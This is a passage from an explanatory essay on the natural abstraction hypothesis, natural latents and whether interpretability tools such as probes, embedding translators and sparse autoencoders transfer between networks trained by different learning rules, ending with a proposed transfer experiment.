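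A match between two systems may not even mean that they use the same features. *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* shows that two systems can get high RSA scores while classifying objects in qualitatively different ways. For example, if objects with similar shapes also have similar textures in a set of photographs, a system that uses only shape and one that uses only texture will place the photographs at similar distances from one another.

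A poor match can count against a rule, as it does for node perturbation, but only if the rule has trained the network properly. Predictive coding's low score in Leutenegger's comparison doesn't count against it, because it didn't train the network properly. The architecture and starting weights also have to be reasonable, since a bad choice of either could produce a poor match even if the rule is right.

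Liu and colleagues say their method can't identify the brain's rule, because several rules may lead to similar activity by the end of learning. They suggest using recordings made during learning and collecting data on tasks where the rules diverge. E-prop struggles on some tasks, so seeing an animal learn one of those easily would be better evidence about its learning rule than another close match on a task that both rules can solve.

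## What does the evidence imply for the natural abstraction hypothesis?

If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, we would expect different learning rules to produce similar activity, although this similarity makes it hard to identify which rule the brain uses. The hypothesis combines several claims, and experiments on learning rules mainly provide evidence about one of them. So far, they support that claim for simple features and highly regular tasks, but hardly at all for concepts such as "tree".

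### Three claims in one hypothesis

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* separates the claims and proposes a different kind of experiment for each.

| Claim | What it says | Proposed experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Abstractability | For most physical systems, a small summary contains everything that matters far away | Simulate a realistic system in detail and measure what information reaches distant parts |
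| Human compatibility | These summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language | Check whether people recognise the summaries that come out of the simulation |
| Convergence | A wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use roughly the same summaries | Train a learner in a simulated world with known abstractions and look for them inside it |

The case for abstractability comes mostly from physics. Balls bouncing in a closed box collide chaotically, so any small uncertainty about their positions grows until only the total energy, the number of balls and the volume remain useful for prediction. This argument doesn't involve a learner, so comparing learning rules can't test it. *The Plan*, Wentworth's 2025 update on the project, distinguishes such "territory-first" work from "mind-first" work.

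Human compatibility is a separate question too, since learners could all agree on summaries that people have no words for. Wentworth, in *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, claims only that "most" human concepts are natural abstractions. A commenter on Sam and Jan's series pointed to anthropological research on folk classification, which seems to show that most societies without writing have a word for "tree" but none for "plant" or "animal". If so, even people, who all have human brains, converge more reliably on some levels of category than on others.

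Experiments on learning rules bear on the natural abstraction hypothesis's claim that different learners converge on the same abstractions, but it isn't clear which learners the claim covers. Wentworth has said that the answer has something to do with limited computation and with evolution, in a sense broad enough to include stochastic gradient descent, but he doesn't know the exact boundary. Huh and colleagues make a similar claim about convergence in the Platonic representation hypothesis, but don't require the shared representation to consist of small summaries.

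In a long 2023 critique, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner divide convergence further into the claims that learners draw on a common set of abstractions, that the set is roughly discrete, and that a sufficiently general learner can acquire anything in it. If the set is discrete, learners may track a gear's speed or its temperature, but not arbitrary combinations of the two. Linear autoencoders trained by plain gradient descent learn arbitrary mixtures of the principal components, so a simple learner can violate discreteness while keeping the right information.

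### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a definition of an abstraction that is precise enough for proofs. It applies to agents that model the world with probabilities. Such an agent explains its observations with latent variables, quantities it can't observe directly, such as the temperature of a gas. A latent Λ is natural over two observations *X*₁ and *X*₂ if it meets two conditions:

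- Mediation: for an agent that knows Λ, neither observation gives any further information about the other, so *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) *P*(*X*₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either observation alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂).

Mediation ensures that Λ contains everything the two observations share, and redundancy ensures that it contains nothing else. An earlier introduction, also called *Natural Latents*, describes Λ as containing "all and only" the information in one part that is relevant to the other.

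Suppose someone draws a coin from a bag in which half the coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. They flip it 20 times, and *X*₁ and *X*₂ are the first and last ten flips. Let the latent be the coin's type. Given the type, the flips are independent, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy holds almost exactly, because either set of ten flips is nearly always enough to identify the type. Nine heads in ten flips make the 90% type 43 million times as likely as the other. Seeing either set reduces the uncertainty about the type from one bit to about 0.003 bits on average.

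Other summaries of the flips fail. The number of heads in the first batch mediates, because it contains everything the first batch reveals about the coin, but nobody can work it out from the second batch. The number of flips in a batch is always ten, so it is easy to work out from either batch, but knowing it leaves the two batches as strongly related as before.

The strict definition excludes some obvious candidates. If the bias could be anything from 0 to 1, it would still mediate, but even 1,000 flips would determine it only to within about 0.03. A batch that size nearly always shows whether the coin favours heads, and Wentworth and Lorell calculate that one batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side won in the other. But the winning side doesn't mediate, because it doesn't distinguish a coin that lands heads 60% of the time from one that does so 95% of the time.

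A looser version, the stochastic natural latent, doesn't require the observations to determine the latent's value exactly. Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a strict one does too. An update to the online version of *Natural Latents* withdraws the proof because of a fatal flaw, so the question is still open.

The two conditions explain why some learned features are not abstractions. In the earlier example of 100 pixels that show one tree trunk, either half of the pixels gives a good estimate of the light level. Oja's rule can also learn the faulty pixel's flicker, but the flicker cannot be estimated from the other pixels, so it fails the redundancy condition.

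### What the theorem guarantees

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, divide the same observations into the same two parts, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and assign the same probability to every combination of their values. Each agent also has a latent that mediates between the parts. The main theorem is that Alice can guarantee her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

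If Alice's latent is natural, she can work it out from either part, so it is information the parts share. Bob's latent mediates, so it must contain everything the parts share, including Alice's latent. Conversely, Bob could use *X*₁ or *X*₂ as his latent, since each mediates trivially. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, it must be recoverable from each part, which is the redundancy condition.

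The result also holds approximately. If Bob's latent misses perfect mediation by ε₁ bits and Alice's misses perfect redundancy by ε₂ bits, the uncertainty about Alice's latent given Bob's is at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits. In the two-type example, if Bob just memorised the first ten flips and never thought about types, his memory would still leave only about 0.005 bits of uncertainty about the coin's type.

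This theorem covers finished probabilistic models, not the procedure that trained them. It doesn't show that a Hebbian rule or backpropagation will reach the right predictions, that a natural latent exists in a given case, or that a learner will use one. Wentworth and Lorell offer only an intuition for the last claim. A learner that can pass on little information should favour the smallest latent that mediates, and one that must cope with losing any single input should favour information that appears in many places.

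The theorem also doesn't guarantee that anyone can easily read Alice's latent from Bob's. Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that information theory ignores how a system encodes information. Encrypting a message preserves all of its information, yet recovering the message may be practically impossible. The small networks that Cao and colleagues trained on oaks and pines show a milder version of the problem. Every network that learned all the properties must have given objects with different properties different hidden codes, so its hidden layer determines whether an object is a plant, whichever learning rule trained it. But only some of the rules arranged the objects by that distinction. The theorem guarantees a weaker kind of agreement than linear probes or RSA measure.

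The critics also object that natural latents depend on how one divides up the world. In the earlier example of two neighbouring pixels, if their values jointly follow a bell curve, each pixel carries about 0.21 bits of information about the other. Their sum and difference describe the same picture but carry no information about each other. Wentworth replied that physical influence is local, which strongly favours dividing the world into neighbouring patches. The critics were not convinced, because physicists often describe particles by their centre of mass and the distances from it. The problem is practical for learning rules, because whitening the inputs redefines the variables before learning starts.

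In 2023 the theorems also applied mostly to infinite distances, whereas a gear's rotation matters a few feet away but not in another galaxy. Nate Soares, in *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research*, found the technical ideas unimpressive but praised some of the intuitions. Wentworth replied that extending the results to finite approximations had been harder than expected. The 2025 paper's error bounds are a real advance on this point. The lack of major experiments, which also worried Chan, Lang and Jenner, is a more serious problem for a hypothesis that Wentworth regards as mainly empirical.

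### From agreement between rules to natural abstractions

An argument from learning rules to the hypothesis needs five premises:

1. Learners with different rules find the same features in the same data.
2. The data cause this agreement, not a shared objective, architecture or training procedure.
3. The relevant structure in the data comes from the world, not from how people collected the data.
4. The shared features are abstractions and not just useful cues.
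5. The pattern extends to more capable learners and to concepts such as "tree".

There is good evidence in a few cases that different learning rules find the same features. Many algorithms learn edge detectors from photographs, Sanger's rule and linear autoencoders keep the same principal components, and recursive feature machines and neural networks both learn wave-like features for clock arithmetic. But in one experiment by Dragutinović and colleagues, SGD learned a number independently of its source, while simplified Muon memorised the combinations.

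It is harder to show that the data, rather than shared biases in the algorithms, cause the agreement. The algorithms that learn edges all favour rare, strong responses, and researchers designed the recursive feature machine around a pattern they had seen in networks. A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* anticipated this problem, urging Wentworth to consider the biases of both the loss function and the learning algorithm and suggesting that any convergence theorem might need assumptions about them.

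Training dynamics could also produce agreement. IAIFI, an institute for AI and physics, describes a proposal by researchers at MIT, EPFL and NTT Research that "entropic forces" act on networks, statistical pressures like those that spread gas molecules through a room. On this view, reducing the error alone doesn't explain why different networks share representations. The recursive feature machine takes no gradient steps on its weights, so such forces can't be necessary for the features it shares with networks, though they might still explain other cases.

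The best evidence that the data matter comes from experiments that changed them. When Saxe and colleagues altered the training data to imitate a kitten's goggles or a monkey's joined fingers, the features changed in the same way under all five algorithms. When Fu and colleagues replaced the numbers in a text with random ones, the last digits could no longer be read from the transformer.

Evidence that features follow the data doesn't show that they reflect the structure of the world. *An Ontology of Representations* (2026), an essay on the limits of universality, argues that current AI systems agree because they learn from photographs, text and other records that people made at human scales, with human instruments and for human purposes. Adding satellite images and medical scans would broaden the sample, but people would still have chosen what to measure. The essay also disputes temperature,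 a favourite example of a natural abstraction, because deriving it from the motion of molecules requires a choice about which microscopic states to group together.

One reader replied that the phrase "just shared data" understates how much the order of events in the world constrains learning. In the reader's model, shuffling that order removed 95% of the signal, and the same kind of co-occurrence signal worked for both text and gene expression. These results show that the model depended on structure in its data, but not that learners with other instruments would find the same structure.

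Radhakrishnan and colleagues added white and black stars to photographs of planes and trucks, which illustrates how a data set can differ from the world. Within that data set, a photograph's class is very nearly a natural latent. Either the star or the rest of the picture is enough to identify the class, and once the class is known, neither gives any more information about the other. But the link between stars and vehicles holds only in those photographs. Two learners could track the same latent there, one using the star and the other using the wings, and then disagree about a plane without a star.

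Few experiments test whether shared features are abstractions in Wentworth and Lorell's sense. Karkada and colleagues came closest when they recovered the circle of months from other words. Their result suggests that the time of year meets the redundancy condition, but nobody tested whether the time of year mediates between those words. Almost all the evidence concerns edges, numbers or small artificial tasks, so extending it to a concept like "tree" is still mostly a guess.

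### When disagreement counts against the hypothesis

*Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) argues that when learners agree on abstractions, it is almost entirely because the learners themselves are similar. In one of its examples, an agent can flip pixels between black and white on a 6 × 6 board. If the score rewards black in the top half and white in the bottom half, an agent under pressure to be compact should learn the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". An agent with unlimited memory could instead store a separate instruction for every pixel. If the score rewards a white rim and a black centre, a compact agent should learn "rim" and "centre". Agents using the same board can therefore learn different abstractions if either their memory or their goals differ.

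The example is weaker evidence against natural latents than it seems. If every pixel starts with a random, independent colour, no part of the board carries information about any other part, so a natural latent has nothing to summarise. The agents' concepts of the halves and the rim come from the scoring rules. A commenter added that if both agents played on one board, each would need the other's concepts to predict the other's moves.

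Wentworth replies that different goals, constraints and selection pressures shouldn't stop learners from converging on the same abstractions, and that a failure to converge would be one of the most canonical ways to falsify the natural abstraction hypothesis. This assumes that the goals and pressures reward general-purpose abilities and that the learner acquires them. Weaker learners may use different subsets of the natural abstractions. Learners in different environments may also differ without counting against the hypothesis, and learners with different senses may need to be very capable before they agree.

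Most disagreements between learning rules don't meet these conditions. In some cases, a learner was too weak or barely trained, like the predictive coding network in Leutenegger's comparison whose third layer didn't learn. In others, the task could be solved in many ways, as when transformers learned the same features for adding nine-digit numbers but not for adding three-digit ones.

These cases do refute the stronger idea that any learner that masters a task will represent the abstraction behind it. Some of the oak and pine networks made no errors but did not represent the abstraction. A learner's resources also matter, as FastICA's greater need for data showed. One reader of the 2023 critique argued that work on the hypothesis should draw more on learning theory, because what a mind learns depends on what it can learn from limited data and computation.

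Wentworth's conditions also risk circularity. If the only sign that a learner is general enough is that it has the expected abstractions, no disagreement between learners could count against the hypothesis. Researchers would need to set a standard for generality before comparing the learners' features, for example by requiring good performance on many tasks outside the training set.

### Do abstractions depend on the observer?

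A learner that sees only through a black-and-white camera can't form the concept "blue". A learner's goals may matter too, since knowing a gas's pressure doesn't help someone who wants to locate one particular molecule. Wentworth replied to the molecule example in a published conversation. He said that, because of chaos, no one can predict the molecule's later position better than the pressure, temperature and volume allow, unless they can measure the earlier state with extreme precision.

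In the same conversation, Wentworth agreed that natural abstractions depend on what an observer can sense. The disagreement is about how much this matters for capable learners. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, but they built instruments and now have concepts for both. Wentworth expects general learners to overcome the limits of their senses in this way, but nobody has measured how quickly the differences between learners' abstractions shrink. These differences can be large in less capable learners. In the simplest version of Pandey and colleagues' artificial retina, changing only the size of the coloured region switched a network from grouping objects by shape to grouping them by colour.

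*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) takes a position between Wentworth's and the sceptics'. It suggests that learners might converge under similar pressures, but that their agreement depends on features they happen to share. By analogy, sharks and dolphins evolved similar bodies because both have to swim fast, but squid, which have no backbone, evolved a different form. According to the post, natural latents are one important source of convergence, but convergence alone doesn't show that an abstraction is a feature of the world.

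Its main example is image recognition. Ordinary classifiers label photographs of apples as people do, but a change that people barely notice can make a network label an apple as a toaster. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several resolutions of each picture at once. Changes designed to fool these networks then made sense to people as well. For instance, the procedure turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and reusing the white as snow. Producing a human-like concept depended on both the images and how the network processed them.

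A commenter objected that the line between natural and convergent abstractions is unclear. Every learner has to predict well with limited time and memory, so if those pressures alone make learners agree, the agreement is about as universal as it could be. That seems right, but no experiment described so far has isolated those pressures. The learners nearly always also share something more specific, such as labels, a preference for sparsity or a convolutional architecture.

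### Which observations would separate these views?

| View | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Natural abstraction hypothesis | Capable learners with different rules, goals and senses all represent the summaries calculated from a simulated world | Equally capable general learners keep using different summaries of the same world |
| *Abstractions are not Natural* | Changing the goals or senses changes the abstractions even in very capable learners | Such changes matter less and less as learners improve |
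| *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* | Agreement fails when the architecture or training pressure changes, or when someone searches for inputs that break it | Agreement survives all of these changes |
| *An Ontology of Representations* | Learners that observe the world through different instruments, or at different scales, settle on different summaries | They settle on the same summaries |

Researchers could help decide between these views by varying the learning rule in a simulated world whose latents they know. For example, two halves of a scene might share a light level, while one pixel in each half flickers independently. Researchers would train networks with the same architecture using different rules, then probe whether each network represents the light level, the flicker or both. A single unit trained with Oja's rule should represent the flicker if the flicker varies enough. A network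 trained by backpropagation to predict one half from the other would benefit from representing the light level, since the flicker in one half doesn't help predict the other. To separate the effect of the rule from that of the objective, the experiment would also have to include backpropagation with a reconstruction objective and a local rule that learns to predict. Even then, a defender of the hypothesis could fairly object that none of these networks is a general-purpose learner, so researchers would have to repeat the comparison with much more capable systems.

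## Would interpretability tools carry over between systems trained by different rules?

An interpretability tool can carry over between two systems even if they share much less than the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts. How much the systems need to share depends on the tool. Researchers have moved several kinds of tool between language models with some success, but all of those models learned by backpropagation.

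### What each tool needs

| Tool | What the two systems must share | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Probe moved with a fitted linear translation | Linearly readable information | Axes, scale and distances |
| Map between two representations, learned without paired examples | Geometry | Axes |
| Dictionary of features | Individual directions, once a map has lined up the two systems | The order of the features |
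| Circuit diagram, which shows how features combine to produce the output | The algorithm | The numbering of the units |

These requirements correspond to the levels of sameness set out earlier. For example, a probe might detect stripes in a network with activities (*a*, *b*) by checking whether *a* exceeds 0.5. In the stretched network (10*a*, *b*), the same probe would wrongly detect a stripe when *a* is only 0.1. A researcher who shows both networks the same pictures can fit a translation that divides the first activity by ten, and the probe then works again. But if the networks computed their answers by different steps, no such translation would make a circuit diagram of one apply to the other.

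### Moving a probe

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) moved probes between three language models from different developers (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B). One probe separated true answers from false ones, and another positive reviews from negative ones. To move a probe from model A to model B, they gave both models 12,800 neutral passages and fitted a linear formula that predicts A's activity from B's. They could then apply A's probe to the predicted activity. The fitting used no labels for truth or sentiment.

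They scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random true answer above a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5. The moved probes kept 81% to 91% of the margin by which B's own probe beat guessing. For instance, if B's own probe scores 0.97, a moved probe that keeps 85% of the margin scores 0.90.

Sadeghi and Becker also tested steering, in which a researcher adds a direction to a model's activity to change what it does. They used the difference between the average activities for the two classes. After translation, this direction kept 44% to 93% of its effect. In 11 of 12 comparisons, that was a smaller share than the corresponding probe kept. Some of the loss may come from the translation, which predicted activity less accurately on the test material than on neutral text. But even within a single model, the direction that worked best as a probe for truthfulness had only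 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference in averages. So even if a probe carries over, a researcher may not be able to control the new model in the same way.

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, chose 300 to 600 reference examples, called anchors, and described each new input by the angles between the model's activity on that input and its activity on each anchor. The resulting list of angles has the same length for every model, so a probe trained on one model's lists can run on another's without fitting a translation between them.

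The probes kept on average at least 85% of their margin above guessing in each kind of task when the model whose probe was moved was chosen by testing that probe on other known models. The tasks included predicting correct answers to trivia questions and detecting unsafe replies. Ordinary probes moved between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which have the same number of units per layer, did no better than chance.

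This method relies on angles, so the models must share more of their geometry than the fitted translation requires. The activity for a picture with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 is at 45° to the activity for a lamp post with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. In the stretched network the angle is only 5.7°, although a probe could still read both properties.

One of the failures Bakker and Louizos found may be of this kind. Probes that predict whether a model will solve a maths problem scored 52.4% when moved to GPT-OSS-20B, where chance is 50%. A probe trained on that model's own activity scored about 78.5%, so the information was there but the moved probes didn't detect it. GPT-OSS was the only model in that test that sends each token through just some of its components. Bakker and Louizos couldn't tell whether this caused the failure.

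Probes also transferred poorly to weak models. On one set of trivia questions, probes from other models all scored near chance on Llama 3.2 3B, the least accurate model, though a probe trained on that model worked well. If a probe failed on a network trained by a local rule, the cause might be the network's lower accuracy rather than its learning rule.

A successful transfer can also be misleading when the models are related. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests in four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model. The probes remained useful, but the successors were derived from the base models rather than trained independently.

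Tsatsos also compared the probes with a classifier given only the text of the request. The probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher on one set of prompts, but sometimes only 0.03 higher on another. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A probe can evidently succeed partly by detecting alarming words, which any system that preserves its input would represent.

### Translating embeddings without paired examples

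A more demanding test is to translate between two models without showing them the same input. Jha, Zhang and colleagues did this for text embeddings, which represent a whole passage as one list of numbers, in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025). They gave each of two models a different set of a million passages. Without matching pairs of embeddings, a translator can only line up the overall shapes of the two clouds of points that the embeddings form. If both clouds were perfectly round, every rotation would fit equally well, so the method relies on irregularities that the clouds share.

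The translator, vec2vec, sends embeddings from both models through a shared network. A second network learns to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, while the translator learns to produce embeddings that the second network classifies as real. The training also penalises translations that change the similarities between passages, or that don't return to the original embedding when translated back.

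Jha and colleagues tested all 20 ordered pairs of five models. For each passage, they checked whether the translated embedding was closer to the correct target than to any of 8,191 others. It was for 82% to 100% of passages, depending on the pair. Six of the pairs are weak evidence because both models are built on BERT, an older language model, and their embeddings matched correctly at least 99% of the time even without translation. For the other 14 pairs, matching without translation almost never worked, so those results show a shared geometry.

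Translation accuracy depended on the kind of text, however. Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on questions and answers from Wikipedia. When they applied it to hospital records, its accuracy in translating embeddings from the model GTR to the model E5 fell from 84% to 1%. The correct record still ranked about 1,400th on average, better than the 4,096th expected by chance. Training was also unstable, so they ran it several times and kept the best run. If vec2vec failed between networks trained by different rules, a researcher would have to rule out a badly trained translator before concluding that the geometries differed.

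### How a sparse autoencoder works

A probe tests for a property that the researcher has chosen in advance, while a sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of features without the researcher specifying them. Sparse autoencoders apply the idea behind Olshausen and Field's sparse coding to a network's internal activity instead of to photographs.

Suppose *h* is the activity of one layer. The autoencoder computes

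*z* = σ(*Eh* + *b*) and *ĥ* = *Dz* + *c*,

where *z* lists how active each feature is, σ is a function that sets many of these values to zero, and *ĥ* is the reconstruction. Each column of *D* is the direction of one feature. *D* usually has many more columns than the layer has units, because a network may represent more properties than it has units. In the standard version, training minimises

|*h* − *ĥ*|² + α Σ *z*ᵢ,

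where α sets the strength of the penalty on active features. Another version, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* most active features for each input.

For example, a layer might have two units and its dictionary three directions: bark at (1, 0), leaves at (0, 1) and snow at (0.6, 0.8). The activity (3, 4) equals 3 times bark plus 4 times leaves, but it also equals 5 times snow. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the penalty is 7α for the first and 5α for the second, so the autoencoder's loss is lower when it describes the picture as snow.

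Preferring few active features can help choose between descriptions, but it can't recover everything. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, no method based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them. Some of what appears in a dictionary also comes from the tool, because the training objective affects which features it learns. In *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles*, Oursland (2026) replaced reconstruction with competition between features, and training on handwritten digits produced prototypes of whole digits rather than elements to add together.

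### Does the tool disagree, or do the models?

The clearest way to measure the tool's contribution is to apply it twice to the same model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They used the same text in the same order for both and varied only the random starting weights. An algorithm paired the 32,768 features of one with those of the other to make the pairs as similar as possible, once by comparing the columns of *D* and once by comparing the rows of *E*. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

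Only 42% of the features were shared. The figure was 30% for an autoencoder with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B. Even with nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Some of these unshared features had clear, accurate descriptions, so they weren't all noise.

Each comparison involved only one model, so this result is not evidence that models learn different features. If someone compared a backpropagation network with a Hebbian network and found that 42% of their dictionary features matched, the mismatch could come entirely from the autoencoders.

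Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, investigated why the dictionaries differ. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and used only the columns of *D* to check how often each feature reappeared. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. Removing the unstable features hardly affected the reconstruction. Many of the unstable features responded to word fragments or punctuation, while the stable ones more often responded to phrases and broader meanings.

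The unstable features of different runs also lay in much the same subspace, so they combined the same underlying directions in different ways. For example, one autoencoder might cover the circle of months with three features at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another with features at 60°, 180° and 300°. The closest pairs are 60° apart and have a cosine of 0.5, so no feature counts as shared, yet both dictionaries describe the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect in artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Those 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, while the other 80 almost always reappeared.

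More data helps, but good reconstruction doesn't show that the features are reproducible. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on small samples of a model's activity with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the large version, but only 2% of the features matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched. They proved that the features must eventually agree if both autoencoders have the same objective and data source, training finds the best solution, and only one best dictionary exists. The circle of months breaks the last condition. Two networks trained by different rules would also break the data source condition, because their activities differ.

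Convincing descriptions of features are not enough either. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that when a language model writes and scores descriptions of dictionary features, the scores can be high even for a network with random weights. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same in a randomly initialised GPT-2, but few of its features were stable across autoencoders, so the effect of learning was visible in the features' stability but not in their descriptions.

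### Dictionaries from different models

Comparing dictionaries across models adds another difficulty, because the models have different axes and often different numbers of units. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired features by how closely their activity correlated on the same text. They then tested whether the paired features were arranged similarly in the two dictionaries.

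The middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B had a similarity of 0.70 under a measure that allows each dictionary its own linear transformation, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. Under RSA, which compares distances, the similarity was only 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairs. Both results are far above chance, but similarity was much higher when distances did not have to match. This fits the evidence from the Platonic representation hypothesis that exact distances are the least reliable part of the agreement.

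The scores also describe only a selected part of each dictionary. Lan and colleagues dropped features that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs whose most activating words had nothing in common, and cases where several features had the same partner. This typically left about 20% of the pairs. The result is good evidence that the models share some organised groups of features, but a researcher couldn't use one model's dictionary as a complete list of the other's features.

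### Networks with local rules, and brains

These studies vary model size, developer, training data and the tool's random seed. Architecture varies less than the range of model names suggests, since all the models are transformers. None of the studies varies the learning rule, apart from any differences between the developers' optimisers.

No published study seems to have moved a probe, an embedding map or a feature dictionary from a backpropagation-trained network to one trained by a local rule. Researchers have fitted new linear classifiers to networks trained by local rules, as Brenig and Timofte did with forward-forward learning. This shows that a linear classifier can extract information from such networks, but not that a probe fitted to a backpropagation-trained network would work on them.

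Earlier results suggest that a probe with a fitted translation should still work despite the difference in strength that Bordelon and Pehlevan found between gradient descent and feedback alignment, but a probe based on angles might not. The SGD and Muon networks of Dragutinović and colleagues represented the same two clues but relied on different ones, so a probe could carry over between them while a steering direction or circuit diagram could give the wrong prediction. The evolved and SGD-trained networks that drew the same skull are even clearer evidence that circuit diagrams may not carry over.

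Researchers have also applied dictionary methods to the brain. *NLDisco* uses sparse autoencoders to look for features in neural recordings that correspond to an animal's behaviour or surroundings. The Kempner Institute's *Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a related method that separated the responses of dopamine neurons into a component for value and one for salience (how noticeable an event is). Both methods learn a new dictionary from the recordings, so they show that the technique carries over but not whether the features do.

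*Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) provides less direct evidence. It applies a sparse autoencoder to a transformer trained on recordings from the visual cortex of mice. Some features responded to particular orientations, but they are features of a model trained by backpropagation to imitate neural activity. The mouse's neurons may organise the same information differently.

In the opposite direction, Cheng and colleagues note that researchers have used recursive feature machines to monitor and steer AI models. These machines take no gradient steps on their weights but can pick out concepts in a network trained by backpropagation, so a tool doesn't have to learn in the same way as the system it reads. But the machine learns from the network's activity, which backpropagation has already organised, so its success doesn't show that it would have found the same concepts in the original text.

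### An experiment on transfer

A direct test is possible with small networks. The researcher could generate pictures of trees and lamp posts in which the light level, the position of the object and the leafiness of the tree vary independently. Four sets of fully connected networks with three hidden layers would learn to label the object, each set using a different method: backpropagation with SGD, backpropagation with Muon, feedback alignment or fully settled predictive coding. The sets would share the same architecture, labels, objective and starting weights, and each would contain ten networks with different random seeds. The researcher would save every network twice, once at a fixed accuracy and once after a fixed number of pictures.

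They would then fit each tool on one SGD network and test it on the others:

- **Probes.** Train one probe for the object and another for the light level, which the labels never mention. Move them with a translation fitted on separate unlabelled pictures, and again with angles to shared anchors.
- **Embedding map.** Train a translator on different pictures for each network, then test whether it matches the two networks' representations of the same new picture.
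- **Feature dictionary.** Train several sparse autoencoders on every network and pair their features by activity on the same pictures.
- **Circuit diagram.** Find the hidden units whose removal most harms the recognition of trees, then predict which units will matter most in the other network and remove those.

The results would need several baselines. Moving each tool between two SGD networks with different seeds shows how much worse it works even when the learning rule stays the same. Moving it to an untrained network shows how well it works with only the architecture and the fitted translation. A probe on the raw pixels serves the same purpose as Tsatsos's text-only classifier. For dictionaries, the match between two autoencoders on the same network sets a practical upper limit. For circuits, removing random units provides a further baseline.

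One simple score would place the result between the first two baselines:

(score across rules − score on untrained networks) / (score across seeds − score on untrained networks).

Suppose a probe moved from one network to another scores 0.92 across seeds, 0.85 across rules and 0.70 on untrained networks. Subtracting the untrained score leaves a gain of 0.22 across seeds and 0.15 across rules. The ratio is 0.15/0.22, or about 0.68, so changing the rule removes about a third of the gain from training. Without the untrained baseline, the drop from 0.92 to 0.85 would look minor. If the scores across seeds and on untrained networks are nearly equal, the ratio means little and the researcher needs to probe a harder property.

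For a purely Hebbian network, the partner should be a backpropagation network that learns to reconstruct the pictures without labels.

The test would be harder to run with animals. Researchers could show an animal the pictures used to fit the translation and record its neurons, but they couldn't restart the same brain with a different seed, so other animals raised in the same surroundings, like the chicks in Wood's chambers, would have to provide that baseline.
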